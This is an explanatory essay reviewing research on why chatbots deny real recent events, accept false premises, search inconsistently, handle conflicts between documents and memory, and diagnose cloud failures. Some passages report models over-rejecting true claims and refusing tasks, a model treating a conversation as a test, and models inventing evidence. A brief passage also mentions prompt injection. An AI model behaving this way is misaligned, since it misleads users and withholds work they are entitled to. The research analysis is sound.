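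The model can avoid this by estimating how much work the deception would take. Anybody can type a false headline, but Copilot's explanation of Coleman's evidence required fake pages from a newspaper and a government department, as well as a second chatbot that happened to invent the same event. Every part of that explanation has to be true, as with the story about a fire above Santa Rosa. Suppose a real event would certainly produce matching reports in five outlets, while a prankster would forge all five only once in a hundred attempts. Matching reports would then favour the real event by 100 to 1.

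Search results are usually better evidence than pasted text because the user doesn't write them. That may be why search settled the question in Karpathy's case. It didn't in the February examples, where the model also suspected the search tool. By then, the idea that it was being tested explained everything the model could see, but the only real support for that idea was the model's belief that the year could not be 2026.

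### When doubt is justified

Some doubt is reasonable, because people do repeat hoaxes. What a model should conclude from having no memory of an event depends on whether it would remember the event if it were real.

Let p be the probability that the event is real before the model consults its memory, and let m be the probability that the model has no memory of it even though it is real. Assume that a model never has a memory of an event that didn't happen. By Bayes' rule:

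P(real | no memory) = p × m ÷ [p × m + (1 − p)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a user's report makes an event 70 per cent likely. If the event was famous and happened well before the training cutoff, the model would almost certainly have learned about it, so m, the chance that the model would not know of it, might be 2 per cent. The probability that the event happened is then 0.014 ÷ (0.014 + 0.3), or about 4.5 per cent. The model has good reason to tell the user that the event probably didn't happen.

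If the event came after the cutoff, the model would have no memory of it whether it was real or not. Then m is 100 per cent, and the probability stays at 70 per cent because the missing memory is not evidence either way.

| Event | Chance of no memory if the event is real | Probability that it is real, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, well before the cutoff | 2% | 4.5% |
| Famous, in the last thinly covered months | 50% | 54% |
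| Small and local, before the cutoff | 80% | 65% |
| Any event after the cutoff, or a private one at any time | 100% | 70% |

ChatGPT's answer about Maduro would have been sensible if the question had been about January 2023. A US raid that captured a president would have appeared many times in the training data, so its absence would have been nearly conclusive evidence that it hadn't happened. ChatGPT applied the first row of the table to an event that belonged in the last row. Gemini's mistake about the year leads to an even lower probability, because a model that treats the current year as 2024 will conclude that an event dated 2026 can't have happened yet.

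Users often don't say when an event happened, so the model may have to guess. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the event, if real, came after its cutoff, m rises from 2 to about 12 per cent and the probability that the event is real rises from 4.5 to 22 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the probability that the event is real is 54 per cent, so the model doesn't need to be sure that it is out of date to stop flatly denying the event.

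#### Memories that have gone out of date

A model's training data may also seem to contradict the report. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. Asked for the date of his death, a model might reply that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", which is reasonable given older data. But data that ends before March 2025 would describe Foreman as alive whether or not he died that month, so it isn't evidence about what happened later. The same goes for data that describes Maduro as president, or that uses the old name of the defence department, which Copilot defended against Coleman.

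Older knowledge can still affect the starting probability. US forces very rarely capture foreign presidents, so a model could reasonably start well below 70 per cent for an unsupported claim that they have. If it started at 20 per cent, it should stay there after finding no memory of the event, and say that the claim is surprising and that it can't confirm it. It would need a much lower probability to say "That didn't happen." Some claims, such as a report that the sun rose in the west, deserve such a low probability whatever the date, because no recent news could make them likely.

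For most reported anomalies, a model should start with a high probability that the event is real, since users usually describe something in front of them. Many anomalies, like a failed backup, are also private, so a model's lack of any memory of them is not evidence that they didn't happen.

### The opposite error

A model that believed whatever it was told would no longer deny real events, but it would also explain events that never happened. Researchers study this error with questions that contain a false premise, which is an untrue claim that the question takes for granted.

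*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six widely used open models on 62,411 invented terms and names, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike", made by recombining parts of real ones. When asked whether the thing existed, the models wrongly treated it as real in 16.2 per cent of answers. When asked what the name meant, which implies that it means something, they did so in 33.4 per cent. Rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3-12B. A "why" question also implies that the event took place, so it may encourage the same mistake.

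The researchers checked that each name was made up by searching a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarding every name that appeared in it. This is the same inference as in the first row of the table, and it works well for a past strike or an old scientific term. It would fail for a strike that began after the collection ended, which would also be missing from the documents.

*MultiHoax* (2025) describes newer models as handling simple false premises easily, so these are no longer a good test. Models still have difficulty with subtler false premises and with confident phrasing. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question took the claims more firmly for granted.

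#### Catching false premises by rejecting true ones

Developers have tried to catch false premises by having a model list the premises of a question and check each one before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested such methods on questions with true premises as well as false ones. The methods that caught the most false premises also tended to reject the most true ones. The researchers traced these wrong rejections to the checking step, in which models rejected premises they couldn't prove.

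They measured this step separately by giving models single premises to judge. One set came from questions about cancer (Cancer-Myth) and another from facts about people, places and works in Wikidata, a public database (Syn-QA²). These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning:

| Premises | Web search | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | Off | 93% | 33% |
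| Cancer-Myth | On | 96% | 31% |
| Syn-QA² | Off | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA² | On | 94% | 76% |

Search made little difference. Extended reasoning made the cancer results worse, lowering the share of true premises accepted to between 21 and 22 per cent. Gemini's near-perfect record on false premises is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that rejected every premise would score 100 per cent on them.

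The harm depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13 per cent. If each question had one premise, and a model checked 100 such questions as accurately as Gemini checked Syn-QA² with search on, it would catch about 12 of the 13 false premises and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones. Nearly two thirds of its corrections would be mistaken. At Gemini's accuracy on the cancer premises, it would wrongly reject about 60 of the true ones.

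When the researchers weighted their results by the 13 per cent figure, simply answering the question was the best method. However, their sample was small, and they counted both kinds of error equally. They acknowledge that false premises may be more common in medicine or law, and that wrongly accepting a myth about cancer could do more damage than wrongly questioning a fact. Their premises also mostly concern settled knowledge. Models that reject true premises they could have known have even less information for judging a premise about last week's news.

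### Telling real news from invented news

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested four models on real and invented market news from February to July 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each of the 195 sets of passages contained one invented report and four genuine ones. The researchers gave the models the date and one passage at a time, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

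| Model | Invented reports called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The models called invented reports suspect about twice as often as real ones, so Zhang and Stadie go a little too far in concluding that genuine and invented news look alike to a model that can't check either. When the researchers told the models that exactly one passage in a set was false, they picked the right one 94 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models can compare passages fairly well but call them fabricated far too readily.

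Suppose again that a report has a 70 per cent chance of being real. If a model with the average rates in the table calls it fabricated, the probability falls only to about 52 per cent. If the model raises no suspicion, the probability rises to about 98 per cent. A developer could therefore use the model's suspicion as a reason to search further, but not as grounds for telling the user that the news is false. Another model wrote the invented reports, so the tested models may have relied partly on its style, and a hoax written by a person could be harder to spot.

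The same kinds of models questioned whether the event was real in only 4 to 6 per cent of their written explanations when they were asked to forecast a share price using the invented report. An instruction to check claims, by contrast, can make a model doubt nearly half of the real news, so its tendency to deny or accept news varies with the task. Someone who asks why an event happened tells the model neither to check the news nor to use it, which may help to explain why chatbots reacted so differently to the news about Maduro.

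### Possible causes of denial

The best-supported cause is that models have learned too little about the passage of time. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested training a model on a description of its own situation, including the fact that its knowledge will be months old when people use it. Recent news should then surprise it no more than it would a person who had spent those months in a cave. This explanation fits the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that models can state the date in their prompt but still write as if it were an earlier year. It also fits Gemini's reasoning, in which it treated the correct date as suspicious. But this evidence is indirect, because none of it compares denials before and after such training.

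Another possibility is that Gemini 3 saw too many tests during training. Companies improve models by giving them tasks and rewarding good answers, and many of these tasks resemble exams, so a model might learn to treat every conversation as an exam. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* relays this idea as speculation and suggests that the habit may also have raised the model's test scores, which would have given Google little reason to remove it. Gemini's reasoning does mention being tested, but that doesn't show which part of its training caused this, and Google has not released the training data that could settle the question.

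Training against manipulation could have a similar effect. People sometimes take control of a chatbot by hiding instructions in a web page or convincing it that it is in some strange situation. A model that learns to resist this may become suspicious of strange situations in general, including real ones. This idea has the least direct support of the three. It comes from another comment on the February post, whose writer was unsure of the technical details. Perplexity offers a related example. A spokesman told WIRED that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. That safeguard contributed to a denial by reducing the computation behind the answer, not necessarily by making the model suspicious.

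A model may deny an event it doesn't know about because it tends not to say "I don't know". When Gemini 3 Pro didn't give the right answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time instead of declining. The figure was 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 51 per cent for GPT-5.1. A model can lack knowledge and still decline to answer. Pęzik and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of questions about events after its knowledge dropped off, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model also from Google, declined 13 per cent. They attribute such differences to the later stages of training, which a company can change.

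Models may also rely on what they learned in training over what is in their context. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs have never existed, the model "may revert to its training data". Google presents this as a problem with hypothetical scenarios, but it could also affect prompts about real changes in the world. Both contradict what the model learned, so it can't always tell them apart.

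The guide recommends telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. That instruction could have led Gemini to accept Karpathy's articles, but it would work just as well for forged ones.

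## Searching for the cause and believing what is found

A model that searched the web on 9 September 2020 could have found which fires were burning in northern California. But models can fail to search, or can search and then disregard pages that contradict what they learned in training.

### The decision to search

ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured when WIRED asked hours after the raid, but it searched and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked two days later. In the Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center argues that old training data can't explain the difference, and that the cause is that ChatGPT searches inconsistently. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the data was probably equally old both times. The comparison covers only one question asked twice, and the web held more about the raid by the second attempt. But news of the raid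 was already public when WIRED asked, so a search would probably have found it.

Live search costs money and slows the reply, so companies don't run it for every message. Automated routing systems decide when to search, based on the prompt and the conversation. Companies don't disclose how the routing works, and they probably change it often. These systems can mistakenly treat a question about this week's news as one that the training data can answer. WIRED called the resulting errors expected behaviour, but the Tow Center calls them a product defect because companies advertise search as the remedy for old data.

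Whether a model searches depends partly on the company's instructions and partly on the model itself. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models. They then switched search off and repeated the prompts that had led to a search. A judge scored the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5.

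| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 |

The researchers also swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models, using system prompts that outsiders had reconstructed. o4-mini searched on 634 of the prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 searches to 169 with o4-mini's instructions. The instructions affected how often a model searched, but the choice of model had a larger effect.

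Claude searched most often, but its accuracy was slightly lower with search than without, so searching more did not guarantee better answers. These differences are small, and the judge's scores came within one point of human scores only 67 to 77 per cent of the time. GPT-5.3-chat's low search rate does not measure how often it failed to search when it needed to, because many of the prompts may not have required a search.

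*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) used 400 multiple-choice questions for which the right decision was clear. Half asked about facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was, as far as the researchers could tell, after the models' training data ended. One asked which precious metal had just fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half tested general knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the arms trade.

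GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 per cent of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 of the 152 it didn't search, it chose "not enough information", so it seems to have detected that it lacked the answer but still didn't use the tool that could have supplied it. Its instructions told it to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may have contributed. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a difference in the researchers' code.

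The wording of a question also affected whether the models searched. About 58 per cent of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "today". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by counting the news questions it searched for and answered correctly, subtracting most of those it didn't search for, and dividing by the total. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 without one. Searches that failed to find the answer also lower the score, so they may explain some of the drop.

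#### Why an everyday question may not lead to a search

The question "Why is the sky orange?" contains no date, name or mention of news. It is much more like the general questions, for which the two models almost never searched, than the question about the price of a metal. Most people who ask it probably want the textbook answer about a low sun, so a system that skips the search will usually be right.

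The word "noon" should lead the model to search, but a model that has already attributed the event to a low sun has as little reason to search as to mention its training cutoff. Search is therefore a weak remedy for the mistake. None of these experiments used anomalies, so the size of the problem is unknown, but the results on wording suggest that users can help by writing "today" and naming the place.

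A model can also miss the cause by leaving important details out of its search query. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80 per cent of users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries models wrote from them had fewer than 10 to 15. Shorter queries often work better, but if the model drops "noon" and "San Francisco", it will search for the causes of orange skies in general.

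### Search results that the model barely reads

A model sees search results as a list with a short snippet from each page, and can choose which pages to open. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied how models handle these lists, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. In one test, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but GPT-5.6 Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

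Search usually worked much better than this. Without search, Luna answered 23 per cent of a set of open questions correctly. Luna and the open models scored between 86 and 95 per cent when they could search a fixed set of results. But with OpenAI's own search tool, Luna opened no page in 54 per cent of the cases in which it searched. Across all the models, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model opened a page and cited it.

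Models may open pages more often for easier questions, so that comparison doesn't prove that reading the page prevents the error. A test that put the page directly into the prompt gives better evidence. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page in the search results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It accepted none when the same page was in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49.

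The researchers looked inside three open models to see what happens when a model has the page and still gives the old answer. The questions were about footballers who had changed clubs, and the prompt contained both the player's current Wikipedia page and a line naming the old club. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it favours at each one. When Qwen3-8B failed, it favoured the new club in some of the earlier layers, then switched to the old club in the final ones. Gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern, but Gemma favoured the old club throughout. The page had affected the models' processing, but not enough to change the answer. Part of the old club's advantage may have come from the line in the prompt rather than from memory.

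The cause of an unusual event could be harder to find in a search snippet than a footballer's club, which is usually in the first line of the player's page. A news report may describe an orange sky in its opening and name the fire that caused it several paragraphs later. A model that reads only the snippet could then confirm the event but would still have to guess its cause.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

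A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between the text a model is given and its parametric knowledge, as when a news page names a new chief executive and the training data named the old one. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, set out the usual way of testing how models respond:

1. Ask the model a question by itself and record the answer.
2. Write a passage that contradicts that answer.
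3. Ask the question again with the passage included.
4. Classify the new answer as the one from memory, the one from the passage, or neither.

The recorded answer doesn't have to be true. The test shows which source the model used, not whether it was right to use it.

Bae and colleagues ran this test on three small Llama 3 models. The models mostly kept their own answers about capital cities, which appear very often in training text, but mostly followed the passage about Olympic winners, which appear less often. In a programming version, the researchers told the models that a function in their code was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it. The models usually used it anyway. Software continues to change in this way after every model's training data ends, and these changes cause many of the odd errors that programmers ask about.

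#### Two results that seem to disagree

Early studies differed widely on whether models usually rely on memory or on a passage that contradicts it. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer from memory about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time.

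Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the passages. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the text describing the original person, so the passage doesn't quite make sense, and a model can pick up on that. A fluent passage has no such flaw. Jeripity Venkata adds that researchers have often compared results from three different situations:

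- The model sees only a question and a document. How convincing the document is then matters most.
- The model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. How well it knows the fact then matters most.
- The prompt tells the model which source to use. That instruction then outweighs almost everything else.

The evidence for the last two is fairly strong. In a test of five models from 2025 and 2026, the models saw a single sentence with a false claim, such as the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 per cent. When the models had first answered the question themselves, those figures fell to 85 and 84 per cent. Claude switched its answer for 95 per cent of the obscure subjects but only 72 per cent of the famous ones. Instructions had a larger effect. All five models followed the sentence every time when told to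 use only the document, and between 6 and 71 per cent of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

The explanation of the original gap is weaker. Jeripity Venkata did not compare convincing documents with unconvincing ones. The test sentences were blunt statements rather than fluent articles, yet most of the models followed them almost every time. Fluent text therefore can't be necessary for such high rates, and part of the gap may reflect how much models changed between 2021 and 2024.

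Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, made the missing comparison with 31 open models. Their basic prompt stated something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Replacing the statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text, typically by 19 percentage points. This supports the idea that convincing documents have more influence. But a document's content can't be the only thing that matters, because adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells made one older model, Pythia-2.8B, follow the text 93 per cent of the time instead of 29. In newer model families, the same kind of paragraph often lowered the rate.

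Larger models generally relied more on memory, though this varied by model family. Rephrasing the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points, so a model has no fixed tendency to rely on either its memory or the document. Two users who show a chatbot the same article may get different answers because they phrased the question differently.

A chatbot that has already denied an unusual event may be less likely to accept an article about it than if it had been given the article at the start. After Copilot denied Maduro's capture, Steven Coleman's evidence did not change its answer. He might have done better by starting a new conversation with an article in the first message, though the experiments on answering first used facts about films, books and people, not breaking news.

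### Documents that are hard to believe

A report that the sky over San Francisco was orange at noon is much further from what a model would expect than an ordinary news story is, so it matters whether models are less likely to accept a document the more surprising it is.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested this by changing the answers in real documents by different amounts. For example, one document lists 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the correct document and 45 mg when given a false version that listed 45 mg. When the document listed 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

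The same pattern appeared across nearly 1,300 questions about drugs, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The further the document's answer was from the expected one, the less often the models adopted it. They also adopted it more often when they had been less confident in their own answer. When their own answers were right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31 per cent.

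Resisting extreme values worked well in ClashEval because the researchers had invented them. A model that learned this habit would still need a way to recognise true extremes, such as checking for independent reports of the same orange sky. People search for explanations mainly when something odd has happened, so the true answers to these searches will be more surprising than average.

Other experiments found similar limits. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that, in moral judgments, models moved towards a suggested view only up to a certain distance from their own. Newer models accepted a wider range of views than older ones but resisted views outside it more sharply. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models trained further on false facts, such as that the official language of Japan is Swedish. Some gave the new fact when they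 answered directly, but when they reasoned first, they recalled it, called it "fictional" and returned to the old answer. Gemini 3 reasoned about real news from 2026 in a similar way.

Telling a model to trust the document doesn't fully solve the problem. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compared plausible and implausible contradictions of what a model remembered, under different instructions. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one was that a dance party did. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower if the passage made an implausible claim than if it agreed with the model's memory.

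When GPT-5.2 was told to use only its own knowledge, plausible passages did more harm than implausible ones. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 per cent with a plausible one. So it tended to believe a plausible falsehood even when told not to, and to doubt an implausible passage even when told to follow it. The second tendency is the problem for a user whose report is true but strange.

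#### What current models tell the user

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models tell the user when a document conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give. They wrote false documents about health, psychology and economics, using 86 questions that every model could usually answer correctly on its own. They gave the documents to five models as material for tasks such as drafting an official leaflet. The models nearly always pointed out the conflict when the false claim was very implausible, but only about 25 per cent of the time when it was highly plausible. Claude Sonnet 5 also refused more of the tasks with implausible documents, while the other models carried out most tasks regardless.

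In a simpler multiple-choice test, about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which users may not see, than in their answers. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the answer from memory, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and still followed the document.

Luo and colleagues count that last response as a failure because all their documents were false. If the document were a true report of a recent event, it would be close to ideal for the model to tell the user that the report contradicts what it learned in training, and then use the report. Researchers can't distinguish this behavior from gullibility by testing only with false documents.

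#### True events after the training cutoff

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested models on true and false evidence separately. They first asked each model several times, without evidence, whether a claim was true. They called the model confident if it gave the same verdict every time. Then they gave it evidence and checked whether the verdict changed.

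One part of the test used true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. The researchers kept only claims that a model had wrongly rejected, then showed that model text from the sources that Wikipedia cites for the event. Another part paired older claims that the model had judged correctly with evidence altered to support the wrong verdict.

| Model | True new claims still rejected after reading the evidence | Confident correct verdicts kept despite false evidence |
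|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 43% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 49% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected nearly three quarters of these true claims even when given the evidence, which fits the stories of Gemini models refusing to accept that the year had changed. Llama3-8B accepted almost all of them, but it probably wasn't judging the evidence well, since false evidence also changed most of its correct verdicts. A good model would score low in the first column and high in the second, and none of the seven came very close to doing both.

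DeepSeek-v3 was also less likely to correct a mistake when it had been confident. On the older claims, it corrected 41 per cent of its confident mistakes and 67 per cent of the others. A model that confidently expects a blue sky at noon may therefore need stronger evidence to the contrary than one that is unsure. These models are all at least a year old, so newer ones may do better, but Luo and colleagues' results show that plausibility still affects current models.

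Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models in her group's tests were harder to persuade about facts that change often than about facts that never change. This may be surprising, because a model could learn that its information about changing facts goes out of date. It is also a problem for recent events, where a model's memory is least reliable.

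Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how much models resist information in documents. Her group collected real web pages for checking claims, and found that direct contradictions were rare and that models ignored the pages less often than artificial tests suggest. Models made more use of pages that addressed the claim directly or were published after it. A clear news report about the orange sky could therefore influence a model more than the experiments imply, though the ordinary claims her group used probably include few events that strange.

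### Finding the event but not its cause

A search may confirm that something unusual happened without showing why. Early reports often appear before anyone has established the cause, and many later ones don't mention it. The model's answer can then either leave the cause open or suggest one that the sources don't give.

The closest general evidence comes from *Sufficient Context* (2024), which sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. When it didn't, models still answered many questions correctly, but for many others they made up an answer instead of abstaining. Many of the correct answers presumably came from the models' training data. That data can't cover a fire that started after it was collected, so if the retrieved text is also insufficient, a model can only abstain or guess.

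Searching can make a model less likely to decline to answer when it should. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved answers to answerable questions but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones. The problem was worst in models that reason at length, in searches that returned poor results, and in long conversations. Abstention improved substantially when the retrieved pages contained evidence that the answer was unknown.

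This suggests that two news reports with equally little information about the cause could have different effects. If one states that investigators haven't found the cause, the model can repeat that. If the other only describes the orange sky and the street lights, the model has to recognize that the cause is missing. A developer could instruct the model to check whether a report states the cause and to say so if it doesn't. Such instructions have limits, though. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with five retrieved passages. Four were on topic but had no answer, and one had a plausible but wrong answer in place of the right one. Telling the models to abstain did not work reliably in that situation.

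Early reports can also disagree about the cause, as they did about which fire had turned the sky orange. A model that finds only one report should attribute the explanation to its source. Luo and colleagues found that models were less clear about which statements came from a document when the document was more formal. A model is therefore more likely to present one person's early estimate as fact when it appears in an official-looking report.

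#### Background articles

The search may miss the event and return articles about the usual causes of such events. A query about orange skies, for example, will bring up many pages explaining how a low sun reddens the light. These pages are accurate and on topic, so a model that matches pages to the question by subject would be unlikely to reject them.

Cao and colleagues built a milder version of this problem into their competition by adding articles found with related keywords that led away from the event. But most of the articles had some connection with the event, so the competition doesn't show what a model does when every article it finds is about sunsets and it has to write its own explanation.

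Such articles shouldn't change the answer, because a search about orange skies returns them whether or not there is smoke over San Francisco. A model could still become more confident in the sunset explanation because it has several reputable pages to cite. The user would see the sources and might reasonably assume they were about today's sky.

A query is more useful if its results would depend on the cause. Searching for "San Francisco orange sky noon 9 September" or for current air quality alerts would return different pages on a smoky day than on a clear one. If thousands of people could see something and a search several hours later finds nothing about it, that is some evidence against a public cause. But an empty search, like a missing memory, reveals little about private events.

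## Explaining faults in computer systems and in the model itself

Engineers with access to a company's private records usually find the cause of a computer fault, and some companies publish it. Researchers can then check a model's explanation against the published cause, which they can seldom do for an event such as a student's bad night.

### Finding the root cause of a cloud failure

Root cause analysis means tracing a failure back to the fault that started it. This is difficult in cloud systems, where an application consists of many small services running on many machines, because a fault in one service can cause errors in others that depend on it. Engineers work from telemetry, which includes metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of a request's path through the services). *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reports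 that the most informative log messages are often rare or buried among routine ones, so engineers also consult metrics, traces, past incidents and configuration files.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 300 recorded faults from two cloud applications. One application had 24 components and five types of fault, and the other had 60 components and 15 types. The models received a list of alerts drawn from the telemetry and a map of how the components depended on each other. For each fault, they had to give three ranked hypotheses naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path along which it had spread.

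The best model, Qwen 3 32B, ranked the right component and fault type first in at most 31 per cent of runs on the smaller application and 3.5 per cent on the larger one, compared with 2 and 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Letting models explore the map step by step did little to improve accuracy, though it helped Llama 3.3 describe routes that existed. Qwen 3 4B used its tools to explore the map in only 23 per cent of its step-by-step runs. On the smaller application, it gave a real route only 2 per cent of the time.

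Riddell and colleagues read samples of the models' reasoning and identified 16 kinds of failure:

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts; treating an imagined tool result as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; getting sums wrong |
| Diagnosis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of its source; blaming one copy of a service without evidence against that copy; picking evidence arbitrarily |
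| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming unsupported causal links; relying on weak evidence; fixing on one hypothesis too early; using invalid logic; making contradictory statements |

Companies often run several identical copies of a service, so an alert may show that the service is failing without showing which copy is at fault. A model that names one copy anyway makes the same mistake as a model that blames the Cedar Ridge Fire for the smoke.

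GPT-5 checked 3,073 runs for these failures and found about five per run. Four kinds were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: fixing on a hypothesis too early, repeating steps, picking evidence arbitrarily and keeping a contradicted claim. A correct answer was at least 45 per cent less likely when one of these was present. But difficult faults could cause both bad reasoning and wrong answers, so preventing these failures might not improve accuracy by that much.

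Runs that relied on weak evidence were unexpectedly more likely to be correct. The researchers attribute this to the task, which required three hypotheses and counted a run as correct if any of them was right. Models often had a good first hypothesis and then used weak evidence to add two more. An engineer using such a system would get three causes even when the model had good evidence for only one.

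The researchers also removed one kind of telemetry at a time. Without metrics, models were typically 7 to 15 percentage points worse at finding the faulty component. Without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at identifying the type of fault. But removing traces often improved the answers. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and they led models to focus on which services called each other and overlook other connections, such as which machine a service ran on.

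All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers chose open models because companies may not want to send such data to an outside provider, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do.

### A wrong cause with a high score

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested models with much less evidence. The researchers collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that gave away the cause. The models had to state an incident's root cause from only its title and a short summary.

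The researchers checked 375 answers by hand, 125 each from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 99 (26 per cent) matched the cause in the company's report, and just seven of those were precise. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained reasoning errors. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 cases.

Tran and colleagues counted those 16 answers as incorrect. But a short summary often doesn't contain enough information to identify the fault, so declining to name a cause may have been the best response in far more than 16 cases. Showing GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents brought its answers only slightly closer in meaning to the published causes, perhaps because past incidents show only which causes are typical.

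One of the wrong answers shows how a vague explanation can look accurate. On 18 July 2022, Google's customers were unable to attach files to support cases for five and a half hours, though they could still create cases. Google had changed the configuration of its Global Service Load Balancer, which distributes requests among servers, and the change had made the file upload service inaccessible. The model instead described a failure of the upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". (An API is an interface through which programs communicate.)

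This answer repeats the symptom and lists several places where the fault might be. It also fails the normal-day test, because the backend service, the API and the database were present on days when uploads worked. The load balancer's configuration was different on 18 July, and engineers ended the incident by switching off attachments and reversing the change.

Standard measures of text similarity still gave the answer high scores. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. In this case the series is "file", "upload", "due", "to", "the", "service", "users", "files". The published cause has 23 words and the model's answer has 39, so a simple version of the score is

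2 × 8 ÷ (23 + 39) = 0.26

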